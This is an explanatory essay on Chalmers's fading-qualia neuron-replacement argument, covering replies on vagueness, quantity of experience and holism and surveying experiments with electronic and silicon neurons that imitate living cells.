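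Joe will still say that he is definitely conscious. Mogensen replies that Robot says so too, and that anyone who thinks Robot feels nothing has already accepted that Robot is wrong. Chalmers's premise is about conscious people, and it is not true at any point in the series that someone is both conscious and badly wrong about their experience. The premise also rests on observation, and nobody has observed an uncontroversial case of someone who was neither determinately conscious nor determinately unconscious.

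The main difficulty is having to accept that borderline cases of consciousness are possible. Chalmers, Searle and Tye all think that consciousness is either present or absent, and it is hard to imagine a borderline case without imagining a dim experience, which is still definitely an experience. Mogensen answers that a sharp boundary is hard to reconcile with the gradual evolution of conscious animals from single cells. He also thinks Chalmers can't assume a sharp boundary in this argument, because what counts as brain activity is clearly vague, so anyone who identifies consciousness with brain activity has good reason to expect borderline cases. This second point seems fair, because the fading argument is meant to persuade people who hold biological theories.

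### Less of the same experience

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, suggests another way for experience to decrease without becoming dim. He thinks that if someone copies a brain so that two brains are in identical states, there are two experiences, even if they feel exactly alike. Whether there are two people is a separate question. He also argues that a system with unreliable or partly duplicated components could have a fraction of an experience.

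In the replacement series, this means Joe's experience has the same quality as Dave's but there is less of it. Joe would be right to say that the uniforms look bright red. This view drops Chalmers's assumption that a gradual loss of experience has to change how things seem. It also differs from Mogensen's proposal in that it can be completely true that Joe has an experience, just as a small puddle completely counts as containing water.

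Mogensen objects that this doesn't explain how the series ends. If decreasing the quantity never changes the quality, then Robot has the same kind of experience as Dave. If the quality stays the same until the last step, which leaves no experience at all, then a vivid experience suddenly disappears, and Bostrom doesn't defend that possibility. One could reply that the last step removes only a tiny quantity, so nothing large disappears. Anyone who replies this way would have to explain what a thousandth of a vivid experience would be for the person who had it, which is hard to do.

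### Losing everything in one step

Block and Chalmers both find it implausible that a vivid experience could suddenly disappear. Block's reason is that brains work through groups of neurons, and he knows of no accepted model of a brain process in which destroying a single neuron has massive effects. Others think Chalmers dismisses the possibility too quickly.

Aides imagines a vase hanging from a rope while someone cuts the rope one fiber at a time. Most cuts make little difference, but eventually the rope breaks and the vase smashes. Aides also asks why the laws connecting brains to experience should be smooth just because physical laws are, given that Chalmers thinks no one could predict experience from physics.

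Sebastián and Martínez, whose proposal Mogensen discusses, make a similar point with an equation. Suppose the vividness of experience, *H*, changes over time at the rate

*LH* + *H*<sup>3</sup> − *H*<sup>5</sup>,

where *L* depends on the number of active neurons. When *L* is 0, a vivid experience settles at *H* = 1. As *L* falls to −0.25, it settles at lower values, down to about 0.71. If *L* drops any further, the only value at which *H* can settle is 0. Removing one more neuron could therefore extinguish a vivid experience.

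Mogensen objects that Sebastián and Martínez give no reason to think vividness follows this equation. Even if it did, vividness wouldn't jump to zero, because *H* passes through every value on the way down, just as the vase passes through every height as it falls. Unless this happened very quickly, the patient would have faded experience for some time while insisting that nothing had changed. The examples show that a small cause can have a large effect, but they don't show experience vanishing without fading first, which is what would avoid Chalmers's objection.

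Mogensen has another defense of sudden disappearance, for people who think that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can know. On their view, replacing one particular neuron means that Joe no longer has a brain. If experience is brain activity, his experience ends at that point.

To explain how the experience could still be vivid just before then, Mogensen imagines writing a sentence about someone's bright yellow socks over and over, pressing less hard on the pencil each time. The words grow fainter until no sentence is left, but as long as there is one, it describes the socks as bright yellow. Similarly, the brain activity that represents a red uniform might become a poorer and poorer example of brain activity without representing the uniform as any less red.

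The comparison depends on how people know their own experience. Many philosophers think that if you try to attend to your experience of a blue sky, you mostly end up attending to the blue of the sky. If so, Joe could easily fail to notice changes in his brain activity that didn't change the color represented. Mogensen only needs noticing anything else to be rare or difficult, not impossible. But someone who thinks experience has qualities beyond what it represents could say that these might fade too, and would have to decide whether failing to notice that would be a serious error.

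Chalmers also objects that a sudden loss would require a discontinuity in the laws of nature. A defender of this biological theory can answer that no separate law connects the brain activity with the experience, since they are the same thing. A boundary that no one could ever locate may still be odd, but people who hold this view of vagueness already accept such boundaries for baldness and heaps. Some researchers also think that ordinary consciousness comes in frames with gaps between them. If they are right, experience may already switch off and on without anyone noticing, because a person has no experience during a gap with which to notice it.

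### If consciousness comes in pieces

Both of Mogensen's defenses assume that the pattern of brain activity is either preserved or lost as a whole. The surgeon could challenge this by replacing all the neurons that carry visual information before any others. Joe's hearing and his headache would then still depend on living tissue. One might expect him to lose his sight, keep the rest of his experience and fail to notice the loss. That would be the kind of error Chalmers rules out, and the fading argument would work again.

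Mogensen avoids this by assuming that conscious brain activity is holistic. Groups of neurons that carry information about sounds or pains produce experience only as parts of an overall pattern that brings all the information together. When silicon handles Joe's vision, the overall pattern still includes vision, but it becomes unclear whether the whole pattern is brain activity. If it isn't, Joe has no experience of sound or pain either.

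This doesn't imply that people who become blind through damage to the visual cortex are unconscious. Their living neurons still form an overall pattern, but it lacks visual information. In Joe's case, the visual information is present, but chips carry it.

Mogensen bases his assumption on phenomenal holism, the view that each part of your experience is conscious only because it belongs to your experience as a whole. Supporters argue that phenomenal holism explains why what you see, hear and feel forms a single experience. It also fits well with global workspace theory. Chalmers accepts phenomenal holism, with some qualifications, so he isn't in a good position to reject Mogensen's use of it.

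If holism is false, Mogensen's reply fails for a surgeon who starts with vision. But one of the main reasons for rejecting holism would also weaken Chalmers's argument. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme thinks that activity within a small region at the back of the brain can produce a visual experience, even if the rest of the brain never gets access to it. If Lamme is right, a healthy person could have experiences they couldn't report, and Chalmers could no longer assume that rational, attentive people know what they are experiencing. Block accepts a theory much like Lamme's, so he can't use Mogensen's reply, but he can reject Chalmers's assumption without it.

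Chalmers would do better with an objection to holism that doesn't support hidden experiences of this kind. Geoffrey Lee offers one and argues that even global workspace theory is compatible with experiences that are conscious in their own right. Mogensen thinks his version of holism escapes Lee's objections because it claims less than the usual versions. For example, it allows the same pain to continue while the rest of a person's experience changes, as long as the pain is always part of some larger experience.

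## How closely artificial parts have matched real neurons

Researchers have connected electronic neurons to living circuits, copied single cells in silicon, and trained artificial networks to predict when a cell will fire. No surgeon has yet replaced a neuron in a person's brain with a chip that does the same job, but these results bear on the premise that a brain made of chips could share the original brain's organization.

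### Same wiring, different cells

In *Intrinsic electrical properties of mammalian neurons and CNS function*, Llinás (2014) argues that "neuronal types are not interchangeable." For example, a cell from the thalamus, a region deep in the brain, couldn't do the job of one from the inferior olive, a structure in the brainstem, even if it had the same connections and released the same chemical messenger.

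This is because the cells differ in their ion channels, the pores that let charged atoms through the membrane. Cells of the inferior olive can keep up a rhythm without input, at about 4 or 10 cycles per second depending on their voltage. When something briefly pushes the voltage below its resting level, calcium channels that are inactive at rest become available, and the cell may fire as the voltage rises again. An input strong enough to make the cell fire also resets its rhythm to the same point in the cycle, no matter when the input arrives.

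A chip that only added up its inputs would do none of this. The finding is compatible with organizational invariance, because under Chalmers's definition a component's next state can depend on its own previous state. A rhythm a cell generates by itself is therefore part of the brain's organization. But a wiring diagram doesn't show that rhythm, so an engineer with only the diagram wouldn't know what to build.

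### Electronic cells in a living rhythm

Crabs and lobsters have a small pyloric circuit that produces a steady rhythm with three phases. *Functional connectivity in a rhythmic inhibitory circuit using Granger causality* describes how it works in crabs. One cell fires in bursts and has electrical connections to two others, so all three fire together as a pacemaker. They inhibit the other cells in the circuit, which fire as they rebound from the inhibition. The timing of each rebound depends on the strength of the inhibition and the cell's own currents.

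Szűcs and colleagues (2000) connected an electronic neuron to cells from the lobster's pyloric circuit whose rhythm had been impaired, and the mixed circuit recovered its characteristic rhythm. So an electronic part can play a neuron's role in a living circuit well enough to restore its rhythm. But this rhythm only requires bursts to come in the right order and at roughly the right times, so recovering it doesn't show that the electronic neuron can time every spike to the millisecond. The result also doesn't show whether the electronic neuron would have changed with experience as a living one does.

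Other experimenters have used a computer to supply part of a living cell. *Blue plaque review series*, a review of the physiologist Thomas Graham Brown's work, describes how Sharp and colleagues did this with two crab neurons. Electrodes measured each cell's voltage, a computer calculated the current that certain channels and synapses would have produced at that voltage, and the electrodes injected that current into the cell. The pair became an oscillator when the computer supplied synapses through which the cells inhibited each other and one membrane current in each cell.

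This experiment comes close to a single step of the replacement story, although it added a role instead of taking over an existing one. The cells' electrical behavior depended on the current they received, even though a computer had calculated it. But an electrode doesn't reproduce everything a channel does. Llinás points out that calcium entering a cell may also change its long-term biology, and an injected current that matched only the voltage would miss that effect.

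Chalmers puts converters between his chips and the neighboring neurons, and real hybrid circuits need something similar. Reyes-Sánchez, Elices and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic calibration for hybrid circuits of living and artificial neurons*, explain that living and artificial neurons usually differ in voltage and speed, so experimenters must rescale the signals passing between them. Doing this by hand is slow and can damage the living tissue, which survives only for a limited time.

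Gerasimova, Beltyukova and colleagues (2023), in *Living-Neuron-Based Autogenerator*, connected an electronic neuron in a loop with slices of mouse hippocampus. Activity in the slice made the electronic neuron oscillate. The electronic neuron's spikes stimulated the slice in turn, and they synchronized with the spikes of the living cells. Because its input was a local field potential, which combines the activity of many cells, the electronic neuron matched the timing of the slice's rhythm but didn't replace any particular cell.

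### A silicon copy of a rat neuron

In *Optimal solid state neurons*, Abu-Hassan, Taylor and colleagues (2019) designed circuits to copy individual neurons, using currents through transistors to represent currents through ion channels. They injected varying currents into two neurons in slices of rat brain, one in the hippocampus and one in a brainstem area involved in breathing, and recorded the voltage. They then used a computer to search for the circuit settings that best reproduced about one second of each recording, and used those settings to predict each cell's response to other currents.

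Across 60 patterns of current, the predicted voltage agreed with the real one by 94 to 97 percent, meaning that the typical error was 3 to 6 percent of the full voltage range. That range was 145 millivolts, so the typical error was about 4 to 9 millivolts.

This measure barely reflects how well a model reproduces spikes, because spikes take up so little time. If a cell fires five spikes a second, each lasting one millisecond, a model that misses all of them but is otherwise perfect is wrong only 0.5 percent of the time. If it is off by 100 millivolts during each spike, its root mean square error is √(0.005 × 100²), or about 7 millivolts, and it would still score about 95 percent.

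Abu-Hassan and colleagues' models did much better than that, but they matched spikes less accurately than voltage. The researchers also report a spike coincidence factor, which is 100 percent for a perfect match and about zero for chance agreement. In the examples they give, the hippocampal model scored 29 and 43 percent, and the breathing model scored 71 and 56 percent. These scores matter more for replacement than the voltage results do, since spikes trigger most of a neuron's signals to other cells.

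The current went directly into the cell body, and in the breathing experiments, drugs blocked signals from other neurons. In a living brain, most signals arrive at the dendrites, the cell's branches, where they can set off further electrical events. The models treated each cell as a single compartment and left out several channels found mainly in dendrites. Abu-Hassan and colleagues think a second compartment could represent those channels. Each pattern of current lasted ten seconds, too short to test slow changes such as long-term learning.

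The predictions for living cells also came from solving the chip's equations in software. In a separate test, a simpler chip with three kinds of channel closely followed its own equations. This is good reason to expect the more complex chips to do the same, but it doesn't show how one would perform in a neuron's place.

### Devices that work at the brain's voltages

Many artificial neurons use memristors, components whose resistance depends on the current that has already passed through them. *Memristors with Biomaterials for Biorealistic Neuromorphic Applications* notes that memristors generally need more than 0.5 volts, while biological signals stay below 0.1 volts. One way to lower the voltage they need is to use protein wires from a bacterium, which make it easier for metal ions in the device to turn back into metal.

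In 2025, engineers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst presented an artificial neuron that works at about the same voltage as a living one. One of them, Jun Yao, told ScienceAlert that earlier versions used ten times the voltage and 100 times the power (*Artificial neuron that whispers to real brain cells created in amazing first*). *Constructing artificial neurons with functional parameters comprehensively matching biological values* reports that the device's spikes are also close to a neuron's in energy and timing. Chemical sensors let ions and neurotransmitters change its activity, and it processed signals from a living cell in real time.

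The sensors begin to address Cao's point that neurons respond to much more than signals at synapses. But a neuron also releases chemicals that affect its neighbors, which the sensors don't do. Receiving a cell's signals is also easier than replacing the cell, because the rest of the circuit doesn't depend on the device's output.

Midya, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial transneurons emulate neuronal activity in different areas of brain cortex*, aimed to match the irregular firing of real neurons. In their device, silver atoms drift between two electrodes and form a conducting bridge that repeatedly breaks. By changing the voltage, the temperature or the surrounding circuit, they could make one device fire like cells from three areas of a monkey's brain, which handle vision, planning a reach and preparing to move. The device ran at roughly 0.6 to 3 volts, well above a neuron's range.

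The researchers compared the device with the monkeys' cells using two measures of how much the intervals between spikes vary. One covers the whole recording, and the other compares each interval with the next. Two cells can match on both and still fire at different times. Suppose one cell's intervals alternate between 8 and 12 milliseconds, starting with 8, and another's alternate the same way, starting with 12. The first cell fires at 8, 20, 28 and 40 milliseconds, and the second at 12, 20, 32 and 40. The cells score the same on both measures, but half of the second cell's spikes come 4 milliseconds after the first's. A replacement has to fire at the right times in response to its inputs, and statistics about intervals don't test that.

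Artificial synapses have also connected living cells. *Organic Transistor‐Based Neuromorphic Electronics and Their Recent Applications* describes an experiment by Juzekaeva and colleagues, who placed a memristor between two unconnected neurons in slices of rat brain. At first, a spike in one cell raised the other's voltage without making it fire. As the experimenters repeatedly stimulated the first cell, the memristor's resistance fell. Once the resistance had dropped by about half, the second cell fired reliably.

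That reproduces one simple form of learning, in which use strengthens a connection. According to *Neural vs Neuromorphic Interfaces*, such devices still fail to reproduce key features of natural synapses. The same review describes artificial networks that stimulate, in real time, cultured neurons and cerebral organoids, which are small pieces of brain tissue grown in a laboratory. The electronics give the living tissue realistic input, but again they do not take over the job of a cell within it.

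### How much computing one neuron does

To build a replacement, an engineer needs to know how complicated a neuron's response to its inputs is. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021), in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, measured this by training artificial networks to imitate a neuron. These networks have layers of simple units, and each unit combines the outputs of the layer before. The more layers a network needs, the more complicated the neuron's behavior seems to be.

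The neuron was a detailed computer simulation of a large cell from a rat's cortex. The researchers generated more than 200 hours of simulated activity, with signals arriving at random all over the cell's dendrites. For each one-millisecond step, the network received the recent signals at every synapse and had to predict whether the cell would fire and the voltage at its cell body.

It took five to eight layers to reach the accuracy the researchers had chosen as good enough. Most of this complexity came from NMDA receptors, which pass more or less current depending on the voltage around them. The effect of a signal at one synapse therefore depends on which nearby synapses have been active, and it can last for tens of milliseconds. When the researchers removed these receptors from the simulation, one layer was enough. Beniaguev (2023), in *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal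 Pattern Recognizers*, a thesis that reprints the study, gives these examples:

| Simulated cell | Layers | Units or channels per layer | Past input used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very simple cell that adds up its inputs | 1 | 1 | 80 milliseconds | 0.9973 |
| Detailed cell without NMDA receptors | 1 | 128 | 43 milliseconds | 0.9913 |
| Detailed cell with NMDA receptors | 7 | 128 | 153 milliseconds | 0.9911 |

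Accuracy here is the chance that the network gives a higher spike probability to a random millisecond with a spike than to a random millisecond without one. A network that scores 0.99 can still predict many false spikes relative to the number of real ones, because each second contains 1,000 steps and a neuron may fire in only a few of them. If the network wrongly predicted a spike in 0.2 percent of the steps, it would produce about two extra spikes per second, though some of these might be real spikes predicted a millisecond early or late.

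The seven-layer network also did well with patterns that were not in its training data, such as signals that arrived together or on only some branches. This matters for replacement because a substitute has to respond correctly to whatever signals the brain sends it. But the network imitated a simulation, so it could be no more faithful to a living cell than the simulation was. It took signals at synapses as input and produced spikes and voltage as output. The study didn't test whether it could reproduce a neuron's release of chemicals or the way a neuron changes as it learns.

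The number of layers is also only an upper limit, as Beniaguev acknowledges, because a better design might need fewer. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) describes such a design. It has about 20 memory units, each of which gradually loses what it has stored, and a small network that updates them as signals arrive. It matched the earlier network's accuracy on the same simulated cell with about 53,000 adjustable numbers instead of around 10 million. A version that first groups neighboring synapses into branches needed only about 8,000.

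Spieler and colleagues' model carries its state forward from one step to the next. The seven-layer network instead works from a record of the last 153 milliseconds of input, like the chain an engineer could make by unrolling Kanai and Ma's two-part device. If each were built into a chip and matched the neuron perfectly, the choice between them wouldn't matter to Chalmers, provided neurons are the right level of detail. It could matter under integrated information theory, which takes account of the circuits inside each chip.

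*The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) uses networks of these model neurons, in which researchers can make each cell more complex without changing the number of cells. As its title indicates, the usefulness of a pattern of connections depends partly on how much each cell can do. This supports Llinás's point in a different way, because replacing complex cells with simple ones could lose the benefit of the original wiring even if every connection stayed in place.

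### Comparing the error with the noise

Abu-Hassan and colleagues note that random voltage fluctuations shift the times of a neuron's spikes even when the input stays the same. A fair test therefore compares how much a chip's response differs from a cell's with how much the cell's own response varies between trials.

Suppose, for illustration, that a cell's spike times vary from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1 millisecond. The real figure depends on the cell and the input. The difference in spike time between two trials then has a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or 1.41 milliseconds.

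A chip might always fire in the right one-millisecond step but be unable to place the spike more precisely than that. If it fires in the middle of the step, it is off by up to half a millisecond either way, which gives a standard deviation of 1/√12, or about 0.29 milliseconds. If the chip also has the same random variation as the cell, the difference between their spike times has a standard deviation of √(1² + 1² + 0.29²), or 1.44 milliseconds. That is only 2 percent more than between two runs of the same cell, and an experimenter would need roughly 5,000 comparisons to detect the increase.

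A chip with no random variation would differ from the cell by √(1² + 0.29²), or 1.04 milliseconds. Its responses would seem closer to the cell's than the cell's own responses are to one another, but it would be a worse copy because it would respond identically every time. Chalmers's reply about noise therefore works best for a chip that reproduces the cell's variability as well as its average response, which is why Midya and colleagues' irregular devices are of interest. The estimate also assumes that the chip's errors are random, not a consistent delay that builds up along a chain.

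Missing and extra spikes are a more serious problem than small errors in timing. The hippocampal model's score of 29 percent would match the cell's own consistency only if two recordings of that cell, made with the same current, agreed no better than 29 percent. If the recordings agreed by 80 percent, noise would explain only a small part of the model's error.

### What a perfect match would establish

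Even if engineers eliminated all these errors, they would have to do more than compare recordings of activity to show that a chip had a neuron's organization. Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025) show this in *Does neural computation feel like something?* with a simulated brain of five neurons. All five fire in response to green light, but only one fires in response to red or blue light.

Gidon and colleagues recorded every neuron's voltage during green light. They then attached to each neuron a simulated voltage clamp, which compares the neuron's voltage with the recording and injects current to remove any difference. When they showed the brain red light, the clamps supplied the missing input and all five neurons fired as if the light were green. Under green light, the neurons already matched the recording, so the clamps injected nothing and the activity was exactly what it would have been without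 them. But with the clamps attached, the neurons could no longer have responded differently to another color.

Gidon and colleagues consider this a problem for the view that computation produces consciousness. The clamps change the computation, so on that view they might change experience without changing the brain's activity. A functionalist can accept this strange consequence, just as supporters of integrated information theory accept that experience can change when a silent neuron loses the ability to fire. Whichever side is right, researchers can't tell from one recorded response whether two systems share an organization. They have to vary the inputs, as Abu-Hassan and colleagues did with 60 patterns of current.

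If a chip passed every such test, including tests of chemical signals and of learning over months and years, it would be functionally equivalent to the neuron at that level of detail. If engineers could make one for every neuron in a brain and connect them properly, they would have built Chalmers's isomorph and answered Cao's doubts. Repeated failures would support Cao's doubts, especially if they always involved the same chemical processes.

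But the match would not resolve the dispute between Chalmers and Block. These experiments measure things like voltages, currents and spike times, and both philosophers would expect a perfect chip to reproduce all of them. They disagree about whether a brain made of such chips would have the original's experiences, and the patient's own report couldn't settle that.
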